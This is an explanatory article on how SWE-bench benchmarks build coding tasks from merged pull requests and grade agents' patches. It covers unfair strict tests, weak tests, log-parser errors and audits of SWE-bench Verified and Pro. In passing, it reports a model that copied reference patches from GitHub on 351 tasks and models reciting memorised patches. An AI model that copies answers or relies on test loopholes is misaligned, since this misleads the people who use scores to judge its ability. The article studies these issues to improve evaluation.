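# Using a single human commit as the reference answer for agentic coding tasks

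## How one merged pull request becomes a task and its reference answer

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading files, running commands, editing code and submitting the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading. Many benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real projects. The makers pick a change that a human developer made, restore the project to its state just before that change, and ask the agent to do the same job. The developer's change serves as the reference answer.

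Most programming tasks have more than one good solution, but a task built from a merged pull request has only one reference answer. How an agent with a different solution is graded depends on how the benchmark's makers turn the pull request into a task and what they check afterwards.

### Commits, issues, pull requests and tests

A repository is a folder that keeps every saved version of a project's files. Each saved change is a commit. A commit records which earlier version it builds on, so anyone can return the project to any saved version. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions, with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each removed one. An edited line appears as a removal and an addition. A patch is a diff saved as a file that a program can apply to another copy of the project.

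When users find a fault or want a new feature, they open an issue, a numbered post in the project's public tracker. A developer who has written a fix opens a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to add the changes to the main codebase. Reviewers can first discuss the changes, and the developer can add more commits in response, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. If the maintainers accept the result, they merge it. A merged pull request may therefore contain several commits, but benchmark makers treat the combined diff as a single change.

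A unit test is a short piece of code that calls part of a program with a known input and checks for the expected output. Projects keep hundreds or thousands of them, and developers run them to find out whether a change has broken anything.

A small invented example shows all of this at once. A website has a function that turns a piece of text from a web address into a page number:

```python
def page_number(text):
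    return int(text)
```

Here `int` is Python's built-in conversion to a whole number. Given the text "7", the function returns 7. Given empty text, or the text "x", Python raises an error of the kind called ValueError and the page crashes. A user opens an issue asking that empty or non-numeric text give page 1. A developer writes the following change, and the maintainers merge it:

```diff
+def _to_page(text):
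+    try:
+        return int(text)
+    except ValueError:
+        return 1
+
 def page_number(text):
-    return int(text)
+    return _to_page(text)
```

The diff changes seven lines, not counting the blank line. The developer moves the conversion into a new helper function, `_to_page`, which tries to convert the text and returns 1 if that fails. The project's test file already had P1, a test for ordinary input, which checks that "7" gives 7. The developer adds three more tests in the same pull request. T1 checks that `page_number` returns 1 for empty text, and T2 checks the same for "x". T3 imports `_to_page` and checks that it also returns 1 for "x".

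### From pull request to task

The method for turning a merged pull request into a benchmark task comes from *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept 2,294 as tasks.

A script first selected pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, a sign that the developer had contributed tests for the fix. To detect resolved issues, the script searched the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". About 12% of the pull requests, 11,407 in all, met all three conditions.

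For each remaining pull request, Jimenez and colleagues reset the repository to the base commit, the version the developer had built the change on. They made the task description by joining the titles and bodies of the linked issues. They put comments on the pull request from before its first commit in a separate hints field, since these might suggest a solution. The original experiments did not use that field.

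Next they split the diff in two by file path. Edits to files with a testing word in their path went into the test patch. Everything else became the reference patch, the code change that the benchmark treats as the right answer (many papers call it the gold or oracle patch). Because the split depends only on file paths, if a developer also tidied up a neighbouring function or corrected the documentation, those edits are in the reference patch too. In the example, the reference patch is the seven-line diff above, and the test patch adds T1, T2 and T3.

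Jimenez and colleagues next determined which tests would grade the task. With the old version of the project installed, they applied the test patch alone and ran the tests in the files it touched. They then applied the reference patch on top and ran the same tests again. A test that failed in the first run and passed in the second is a fail-to-pass test, and this change ties it to the developer's fix. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that existing behaviour is preserved. Any test that failed in the second run is excluded from grading. Together, a task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests are its task tests.

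| Test | What it checks | Before the reference patch | After it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | empty text gives 1 | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| T2 | "x" gives 1 | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| T3 | the helper `_to_page` gives 1 for "x" | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| P1 | "7" gives 7 | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |

This stage removed four fifths of the remaining candidates. Roughly half dropped out because something failed to install, apply or run. Jimenez and colleagues also removed every task without a fail-to-pass test, since the tests in such a task can't distinguish a fixed program from a broken one.

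Another filter would have removed the `page_number` task. T3 fails in the first run because `_to_page` does not exist yet, so Python reports an ImportError. Jimenez and colleagues searched the logs of the first run for ImportError and AttributeError, and dropped every task where either appeared. They reasoned that developers name new functions more or less arbitrarily, so nobody could guess such a name from the issue. The example keeps T3 because it is the simplest kind of strict test, one that requires an implementation detail not given in the task. The filter catches strict tests only when they leave one of those two error names in the log. A test that requires the exact wording of a message fails without either error, so the filter misses it.

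Most SWE-bench tasks have only one test that checks for the new behaviour. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. A few tasks with very many fail-to-pass tests raise the average to 9.1.

### What the agent sees

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) write that a model receives the repository as it stood before the merge, along with the title and body of the issue. Only the grader receives the reference patch, the test patch and the lists of task tests.

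*Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench*, by tadamcz, describes a published version of this set-up from the agent's side (Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks on new models). The agent gets a working copy of the project with no internet access, tools for searching and editing files, a limit of a million tokens, and the text of the issue. It can run any command, including the tests already in the repository. In the example, it could find P1 and check its work against it. It cannot find out that T1, T2 and T3 exist, or that one of them looks for a function called `_to_page`. When it submits, it gets a message that its answer has been received and that no feedback will follow.

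The code change the agent leaves behind is the candidate patch. The reference patches in SWE-bench are mostly short. They change 32.8 lines on average and about 15 in the median task, in codebases that average 438,000 lines.

### Grading a candidate patch

Grading repeats the second test run with the candidate patch in place of the reference patch. The official grading code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, starts a fresh copy of the old repository and tries four commands in turn to apply the candidate patch. The last command tolerates surrounding lines that do not quite match. If none of the commands works, the task counts as failed.

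A script then puts the developer's tests in place. According to the comments in tadamcz's version, the script resets every file that the test patch touches to its state at the base commit, applies the test patch, and runs the tests. The reset discards any edits the agent may have made to those files, so the agent can't benefit from deleting an awkward test or get credit for adding good new ones there.

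Finally the program reads the results for the task tests and ignores any others. A task test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. The benchmark calls the task resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passed. Writing r for the reference patch and c for the candidate patch, the whole scheme comes to this:

```
pass(t, c) = 1 if test t passes with patch c applied, otherwise 0

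F = { t : pass(t, no patch) = 0 and pass(t, r) = 1 }    fail-to-pass
P = { t : pass(t, no patch) = 1 and pass(t, r) = 1 }    pass-to-pass

resolved(c) = the minimum of pass(t, c) over all t in F ∪ P
```

An agent's score on the benchmark is the share of tasks with resolved(c) = 1. Because the formula takes a minimum, failing one test out of a hundred gives zero, the same as failing all of them.

Although the method never compares any code, the reference patch determines which tests a candidate patch must pass. Together, F and P contain all the tests in the executed files that pass with r applied, whether or not they pass with no patch. A candidate patch must therefore pass every one of these tests that the reference patch passes, and the reference patch gets full marks by construction.

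Small differences between versions of the grading code can change a verdict. The official code accepts a skipped pass-to-pass test but not a skipped fail-to-pass test, and it counts tests that the project has marked as expected failures as passes. The version by tadamcz accepts only a plain pass. For a few JavaScript projects added to the benchmark family later, the official code counts a test as passed unless it appears as failed in the log.

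### Three candidate patches

Suppose three agents attempt the `page_number` task. The first submits Patch A:

```diff
+from contextlib import suppress
+
 def page_number(text):
-    return int(text)
+    with suppress(ValueError):
+        return int(text)
+    return 1
```

`suppress`, from Python's standard library, skips the rest of a block of code when a given error occurs, without raising the error. If the conversion fails, Python moves on to the last line and returns 1. Patch A gives the same result as the reference patch for any text, with five changed lines and no helper.

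Patch B is shorter. It adds two lines:

```diff
 def page_number(text):
+    if text == "":
+        return 1
     return int(text)
```

That deals with empty text. The text "x" still crashes the page.

Patch C copies the reference patch line for line and also rewrites `page_title`, a function elsewhere in the project that is unrelated to the issue and that no test covers. The patch changes 17 lines in total.

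| Test | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: empty text | pass | pass | pass |
| T2: "x" | pass | fail | pass |
| T3: helper `_to_page` | fail | fail | pass |
| P1: "7" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tests passed | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Resolved | no | no | yes |

Patch A is a valid alternative, which does what the task asks in a different way from the reference patch. The grader fails it even though it is correct, which is a false rejection. Patch B is a partial fix, which meets only some of the task's requirements, so the grader is right to fail it. Both patches score zero. The official code does have an intermediate label, "partial", for patches that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but only the "full" label counts towards the score. Even if "partial" counted, it would not distinguish A from B, because both would receive it.

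Patch C also rewrites `page_title`, an extra change that the task did not need. The task tests never call that function, so the verdict would be the same whether the rewrite improved it, left its behaviour alone or broke it. If the rewrite broke something, the verdict is a false acceptance, meaning the grader passed a wrong or incomplete patch.

The import in T3 causes fairly limited problems here because it sits inside the test. If the developer had put it at the top of the test file, as many do, Python could not have loaded the file without `_to_page`. All four tests, including P1, would then have failed before the reference patch and passed after it, and Patch A would have scored 0 of 4.

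### Plausible and correct

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) treats an edit as solving the issue if the fail-to-pass tests pass, and as not having broken unrelated parts of the code if the pass-to-pass tests pass. Researchers in automated program repair, an older field that builds programs to fix bugs without human help, have learned to be more careful. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

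Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible patches from correct ones in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 39 studies and benchmarks. A patch is plausible if it passes a particular set of tests, and correct if the patched program behaves as intended for every input it is meant to handle. Whether passing the tests shows that a patch is correct depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether they ran properly. Wu and colleagues observe that labels like "resolved" often blur the difference between plausible and correct.

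A patch can be plausible without being correct. Suppose a patch adds a helper named `_to_page` that returns 1 if the text is empty or exactly "x" and otherwise calls `int`. It passes all four tests, so it is plausible and SWE-bench would count the task as resolved, but it crashes on "abc". Patch A, by contrast, is correct but not plausible under these tests.

Patches like A are common enough to matter. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that its reviewers judged correct. About a quarter of them (45) differed in code from the developer's patch, and some of those changed a different place in the program. The figure comes from one set of patches, so it is a poor guide to how often a modern agent departs from the reference, but it shows that a departure is not always a mistake.

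Jimenez and colleagues considered it a strength of SWE-bench that a model may produce a solution that differs from the reference, but they also wrote that running tests is not enough to establish that generated code is reliable.

### What one commit has to do

By this point a single pull request has taken on several jobs that a person designing an exam would do separately.

The merged pull request sets the scope of the task. Nobody wrote a specification for the agent. The issue is a message from a user to the maintainers, often written before anyone knew what the fix would look like. The developer decided what would count as a fix while writing the code, and the agent has to make the same decisions from the issue alone.

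The pull request supplies the tests, which the developer normally writes with the solution already in view. A test like T3 made sense for the developer to write, since it checks the new code where it does its work. It became a problem only when someone else later used it to grade other people's solutions.

The merged pull request also provides the reference answer. The second test run shows that the task is possible and that the tests work, which is an advantage over tasks invented from scratch. The merge is also evidence of quality. Brand and Denain give two reasons for trusting the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that OpenAI put together in 2024: the original changes were merged, and people screened the tasks. But a merge shows only that maintainers judged the change good enough to include, not that they judged it the smallest change that would work or better than the alternatives.

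Reference patches often seem to go beyond the issue. Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 patches by early models closely and found that many of the corresponding reference patches also made structural improvements, some of them to prevent future problems. The models wrote much less. Patches from Claude 2, the strongest model in their main comparison, averaged 19.6 lines, while the reference patches for the same tasks averaged 44.1. Some of that gap is surely unfinished work, since Claude 2 resolved under 5% of the tasks even when it received the right files to edit. Some of it is probably work that the issue didn't require, but line counts alone aren't enough to separate the two.

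Task makers rely so heavily on one commit because it saves work. Once the scripts exist, makers can turn a pull request into a task without anyone writing a question, a solution or a test, and they can keep adding tasks as projects merge new changes.

Benchmark makers use the resulting answer key in three ways. They can run the task tests, as SWE-bench does, to check whether the candidate patch behaves like the reference patch on the inputs the developer chose to test. They can compute diff similarity, which measures how closely the text of the candidate patch matches that of the reference patch. Or they can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a person or a judge model (a language model that reads the patch and returns a verdict) mark each criterion as met or unmet.

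## When the pull request's tests reject a valid solution

A valid solution fails the task's tests when they depend on something only the reference patch has, such as the name of a new function, its arguments, its return value or the wording of a message. It also fails when the pull request fixed several problems and the tests cover all of them, but the task description mentions only one.

Developers write such tests, like T3 in the `page_number` example, when they already have the fix, to catch later changes that break it. The tests cause problems in training as well as on benchmarks, because an agent whose correct solution fails them gets no reward. In *Arctic-SWE*, a paper on training coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 training tasks built from pull requests. They found 1,233 in which the tests were otherwise sound but required behaviour that the issue never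 mentioned, and they rewrote those issues to include it.

### Three tasks with unfair tests

Pylint is a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It comes with a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give the type of a value. The user would like the diagram to show `a : String` for an argument marked as text. The developer's fix includes a new function, `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports it near the top:

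```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The user never mentioned `get_annotation`, and an agent can fix the diagrams without a function of that name. If it does, Python raises an ImportError while loading the test file, and none of the tests in it run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this task as its example of a strict test. The SWE-bench team searched their logs for this kind of error, so their filter should have removed the task, but it passed both the filter and a later human screening.

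In sympy-18199, the pull request fixed more than the task description covers. Sympy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the answer x = 0 when p divides a. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0 on division by 17. The pull request fixed this, but it also closed two other issues and made the function work for values of p that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three, so some of them test unstated behaviour. OpenAI reports that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

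The example in OpenAI's 2024 post, scikit-learn-14520, has both faults. In the issue, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, points out that a method's `copy` option has no effect because the code always uses `copy=False`, and asks whether they are missing something. Making the option work would be a reasonable fix, but the developers decided to retire it. The test passes only if using `copy` triggers a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is going away) that matches a 20-word message, including two version numbers. The developers settled that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent might guess that they wanted a warning, but it could hardly guess the text.

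### The 2024 screening

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. For this, 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed a random 1,699 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions, with 2 and 3 counting as severe. The developers had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's team had carefully labelled, but they did not need to know the projects beforehand.

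OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each question, so one reviewer's rating was enough to remove a task. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might fail valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious faults, which left about 540. It kept as many of the hardest ones as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

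The 61.1% includes every task whose tests worried at least one reviewer, so the share with unfair tests is probably a good deal lower. OpenAI thought the filter was likely to be overzealous. Clear-cut cases were much rarer. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found only 112 excluded tasks where all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, the issue was clear and nothing else was seriously wrong.

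Still, the screening removed many tasks that were close to impossible. The best published score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It examined 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

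The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Strict tests ("narrow" in OpenAI's audit) accounted for 35.5% of the tasks, and tests of unstated behaviour ("wide") for 18.8%. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI considered the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. It stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

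The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives it as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so one would expect unfair tests to be more common among them. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, 49 of them with strict tests and 26 with tests of unstated behaviour. That is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks, where a strict test can go unnoticed if most agents happen to pick the name or value it checks for.

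### Lower and higher estimates

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were flawed. They relied on the merges, the human screening and some checking of their own. The five best submissions on the leaderboard had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of these by hand for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. If all 85 are flawed at that rate, the error rate for the whole benchmark is about 6%. If the tasks that only one or two submissions solved are also flawed at that rate, it is about 10%.

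A merge is weak evidence that a pull request's tests accept other valid fixes, because maintainers have no reason to check this. Human screening is better evidence, but every task in OpenAI's February audit had passed it. Brand and Denain found 35% of the hard tasks invalid, while OpenAI found 59%. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, so leniency doesn't explain their lower figure. They even counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even with a sample of only 40. My best guess is that OpenAI's figure is higher because six or more engineers per task notice flaws that a smaller team misses.

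 that six or more engineers per task notice flaws that a smaller team misses.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), one of two later studies that covered all 500 tasks, compared each issue with its pull request and the surrounding discussion, and found that the two did not match in 68 tasks. In 12 of these, the pull request resolved several issues but the task description gave only one, as in sympy-18199. In astropy-13033, the user asks for an error that says which columns are missing, but the test checks for one exact sentence. *PAIChecker* lists no other task with a test this strict, although OpenAI found 49 strict tests in a much smaller set. The 68 tasks also include some where the developer's own fix was faulty or unfinished, so the count isn't really a measure of unfair tests.

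To detect unfair tests directly, Aggarwal and Hu showed two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. They checked the method on 206 tasks for which earlier reviews and agents' results already suggested whether the tests were fair. It flagged 89% of the tasks with unfair tests and 4% of those with fair tests.

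| Estimate for SWE-bench Verified | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 that the top five submissions failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | all 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | all 500 | 117 | 23% |

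A flag from Aggarwal and Hu means that some reasonable fix would fail, which is a lower bar than "extremely difficult or impossible". This probably explains part of the difference between 117 and 82.

They also regraded real patches. From the 30 best public submissions, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed fail-to-pass tests on the flagged tasks without breaking any pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests by removing requirements that the task description doesn't specify. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

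In django-11790, for example, a user wants a login form's HTML to include the maximum username length again. The original test requires the program to store that length as the number 255. Some agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same HTML. When the test checked the HTML instead, 22 of 23 regraded patches passed. In pylint-4661, the user wants pylint to keep its data under `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the folder for cached files. None of the 30 submissions had passed under the original grading, but all 30 regraded patches passed a looser test.

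An incorrect patch can pass a weaker test. The looser pylint test, for example, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody asked for. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed, so some of the 61% comes from weaker tests alone. In a further run, the model did not see the judges' comments and could decline to loosen a test. It left all 79 unflagged tasks alone but still loosened 82 of the 108 flagged ones, and 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed. This is fairly good evidence that the flagged tests differ from the unflagged ones, though the agreement may partly reflect the fact that Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

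### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The agent gets a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, in addition to a problem statement. In principle this deals with cases like `get_annotation`, because the added text can include the names the agent needs to use. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well.

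OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and studied the repository and the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30%. These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February, and they leave out any flawed tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

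OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- strict tests
- descriptions that omit something the tests check, which is its new name for the "wide" tests of February
- descriptions that point the agent in the wrong direction
- tests that cover too little, so that incomplete fixes pass

Tests of the last kind do not reject valid solutions, so the number of tasks with false rejections must be somewhat below the totals. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from the OpenLibrary project. The description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it and did not name a replacement.

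In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and that the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The most common reason was a fault in the grading set-up or the environment, which affected 247 tasks. Another 141 had tests that required something missing from the instructions.

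One such task, from the security scanner vuls, requires the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Agents did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test passes only if the name is `Sample`, because the developer's code removes the `.app` extension. No system had solved the task until the engineers added this rule to the instructions. They left the test unchanged, and all five systems they tried then solved it, so in this case the agents had failed because they lacked information, not skill.

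### Remembering the reference patch

An agent can pass a strict test without any hint in the description if its model was trained on the reference patch. The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so most models' training data probably includes their code, issues and release notes. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify. While working on this task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django, a web framework, did add it in version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

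OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memories of each task in Verified. Another model, GPT-5, had the reference patch and tests in front of it and spent up to 15 turns trying to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks exactly:

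- GPT-5.2 saw one line of the issue for django-11451 and supplied the exact condition that the developer had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astropy-13236 patch word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of django-11099. It recited details of the description and the patch, down to the line numbers.

These are chosen examples, and OpenAI does not say how often such recall occurs. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens by revealing each issue piece by piece to models that had no access to the code, while human experts watched for details the models had not yet been given. Every model they tested recalled specific content from the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks. In a separate experiment, they disguised the repositories by renaming things, reordering the code and rewriting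 parts of it without changing what it does. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models, so it doesn't seem to make the work harder in general. But the drop reflects every kind of familiarity with the repositories, including general knowledge of Django's code, and only some of it can come from remembering particular patches.

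Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputes that memorisation explains its models' recent gains. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified in April 2026, describes a patch that reproduced the reference patch's exact helper functions. The model seemed to recall the original only after building and testing its own solution. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to find patches that looked memorised and rescored the models without those tasks. At the auditor's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the model's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation probably does not explain most of that lead. Anthropic adds that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, where unfair tests are most common.

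A model with internet access can look up the reference patch even if it hasn't memorized it. While preparing the new version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### What false rejections do to a high score

Suppose an agent writes a correct patch for a share s of the tasks, a share u of the tasks have unfair tests, and a correct patch gets past an unfair test with probability q. If the agent does equally well on fair and unfair tasks, and no wrong patch ever passes, then

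```
score = s × (1 − u × (1 − q))
```

Taking the 82 flawed tasks from OpenAI's February audit as the unfair ones gives u = 0.164. With q = 0, so that no correct patch passes an unfair test, the results are:

| Tasks the agent really solves (s) | Score | Share of its failures that are false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.8% | 14% |
| 80% | 66.9% | 40% |
| 95% | 79.4% | 76% |
| 100% | 83.6% | 100% |

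The unfair tests hardly matter for a weak agent, because most of its failures are real mistakes, but they cause most of a strong agent's failures. Even a perfect agent would score only 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

Later models went well past that limit. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82, even if it solved every other task. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for its successor, Mythos 5, which means at least about 60 of the 82. Most of these tasks were evidently not impossible. The models may have remembered the reference patch, worked out what the developers would do from the surrounding code, or guessed well, and the score would be the same in each case.

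This also means q differs between agents, which can change their ranking. An agent that correctly solves 95% of the tasks but gets past unfair tests a fifth of the time scores 82.5%. One that correctly solves 90% but gets past unfair tests three fifths of the time, perhaps because it has memorized more patches, scores 84.1% and ranks higher.

Something similar happens with real submissions. When Aggarwal and Hu counted every patch that passed the loosened tests as a success, each of the top 30 submissions gained 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them changed rank. The two that had tied for first dropped to third and fourth. These gains are upper limits, since some of the patches are surely wrong, but loosening the tests of unflagged tasks added only 2 to 6 tasks per submission. By comparison, the 1.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on Verified is eight tasks.

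## When the tests accept a wrong or incomplete fix

A patch can also pass every task test without correctly completing the task. A pull request's tests cover only a few inputs, and the patch may mishandle others. SWE-bench can miss further errors because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed, and its log parser sometimes misreads the test results.

### Inputs that no test tries

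Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue behind seaborn-3010 is a request for it to handle missing data. The developer's test has missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch drops the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the developer's test, but the function still crashes when only x has missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the fault by adding a test for that case.

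Researchers first looked for such patches by hand. In 2024, SWE-bench+ compared the passing patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, to the developers' pull requests. It judged 31% of the patches suspicious because the tests were too weak to show whether the fix worked (a later version of the study gives 25%). It also reported that for about a third of the passing patches, the solution appeared in the issue or in the comments below it. Critics disputed this second figure because the leaderboard's rules forbid showing a model the hints field, which holds the comments. Their objection doesn't affect the finding about weak tests, and it doesn't apply where the fix is in the issue text itself, as it seems to be for sympy-16766.

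Checking by hand is slow, which is why SWE-bench+ covered a single agent. For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues automated most of the work with GPT-4o. The model read the issue and the pull request's tests, chose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, and wrote 61 versions of those tests per task. The researchers then ran the new tests on the reference patch and on every candidate patch that had passed the original tests. When a candidate behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been insufficient.

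They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on the Verified tasks (15.7%) and 170 of 599 on the Lite tasks (28.4%).

The same team found the faults in the log parser. In django-13710, the log entry for one test runs over two lines, and the parser mistook the second line, "Regression for #9362", for the test's name. Mistakes like this affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Few of these mistakes changed a verdict, but with a corrected parser, 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite turned out to have failed.

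Together, the new tests and the new parser overturned 169 passes on Verified and 176 on Lite. That changed 11 of 45 places on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, so they tied at 53.6%. The average Verified submission lost fewer than four tasks, which affects close rankings but little else. Later searches found far more passes that should be overturned.

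### Tests that the benchmark leaves out

A project may have hundreds of test files, and a change in one place can break something tested in a distant file. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took the 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks for three agents and ran every test file in each project on them. They ignored tests that the reference patch also failed, tests whose results varied over 20 runs, and tests of coding style, such as a ban on trailing spaces. Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

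| Agent | Tasks passed | Patches that failed the full tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The django-13279 task, for example, is to write session data in an older format under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the task tests but failed an existing test of `_legacy_decode`, the function that reads the older format. The patch apparently wrote data that Django could not read back.

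An accepted patch that fails tests in files the pull request did not modify is about the clearest evidence of false acceptance available. The agent already had those tests in its copy of the project and could have run them, so the failure can't be blamed on a hidden requirement, as it can with a strict test. A simple remedy is for benchmarks to run all the functional tests by default, though this makes runs longer.

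### How PatchDiff looks for differences

To find wrong patches that even the developers' full set of tests would miss, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for an input on which the candidate patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in five steps:

1. PatchDiff skips any candidate patch that matches the reference patch apart from comments. For the others, it adds logging to every function that either patch modifies and runs the project's tests on both versions. Whenever a test reaches a modified function, the log records the chain of calls that led there.
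2. In each chain, the first function outside the test code becomes a target function. Developers test these functions directly, so they usually have definite expectations of them. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
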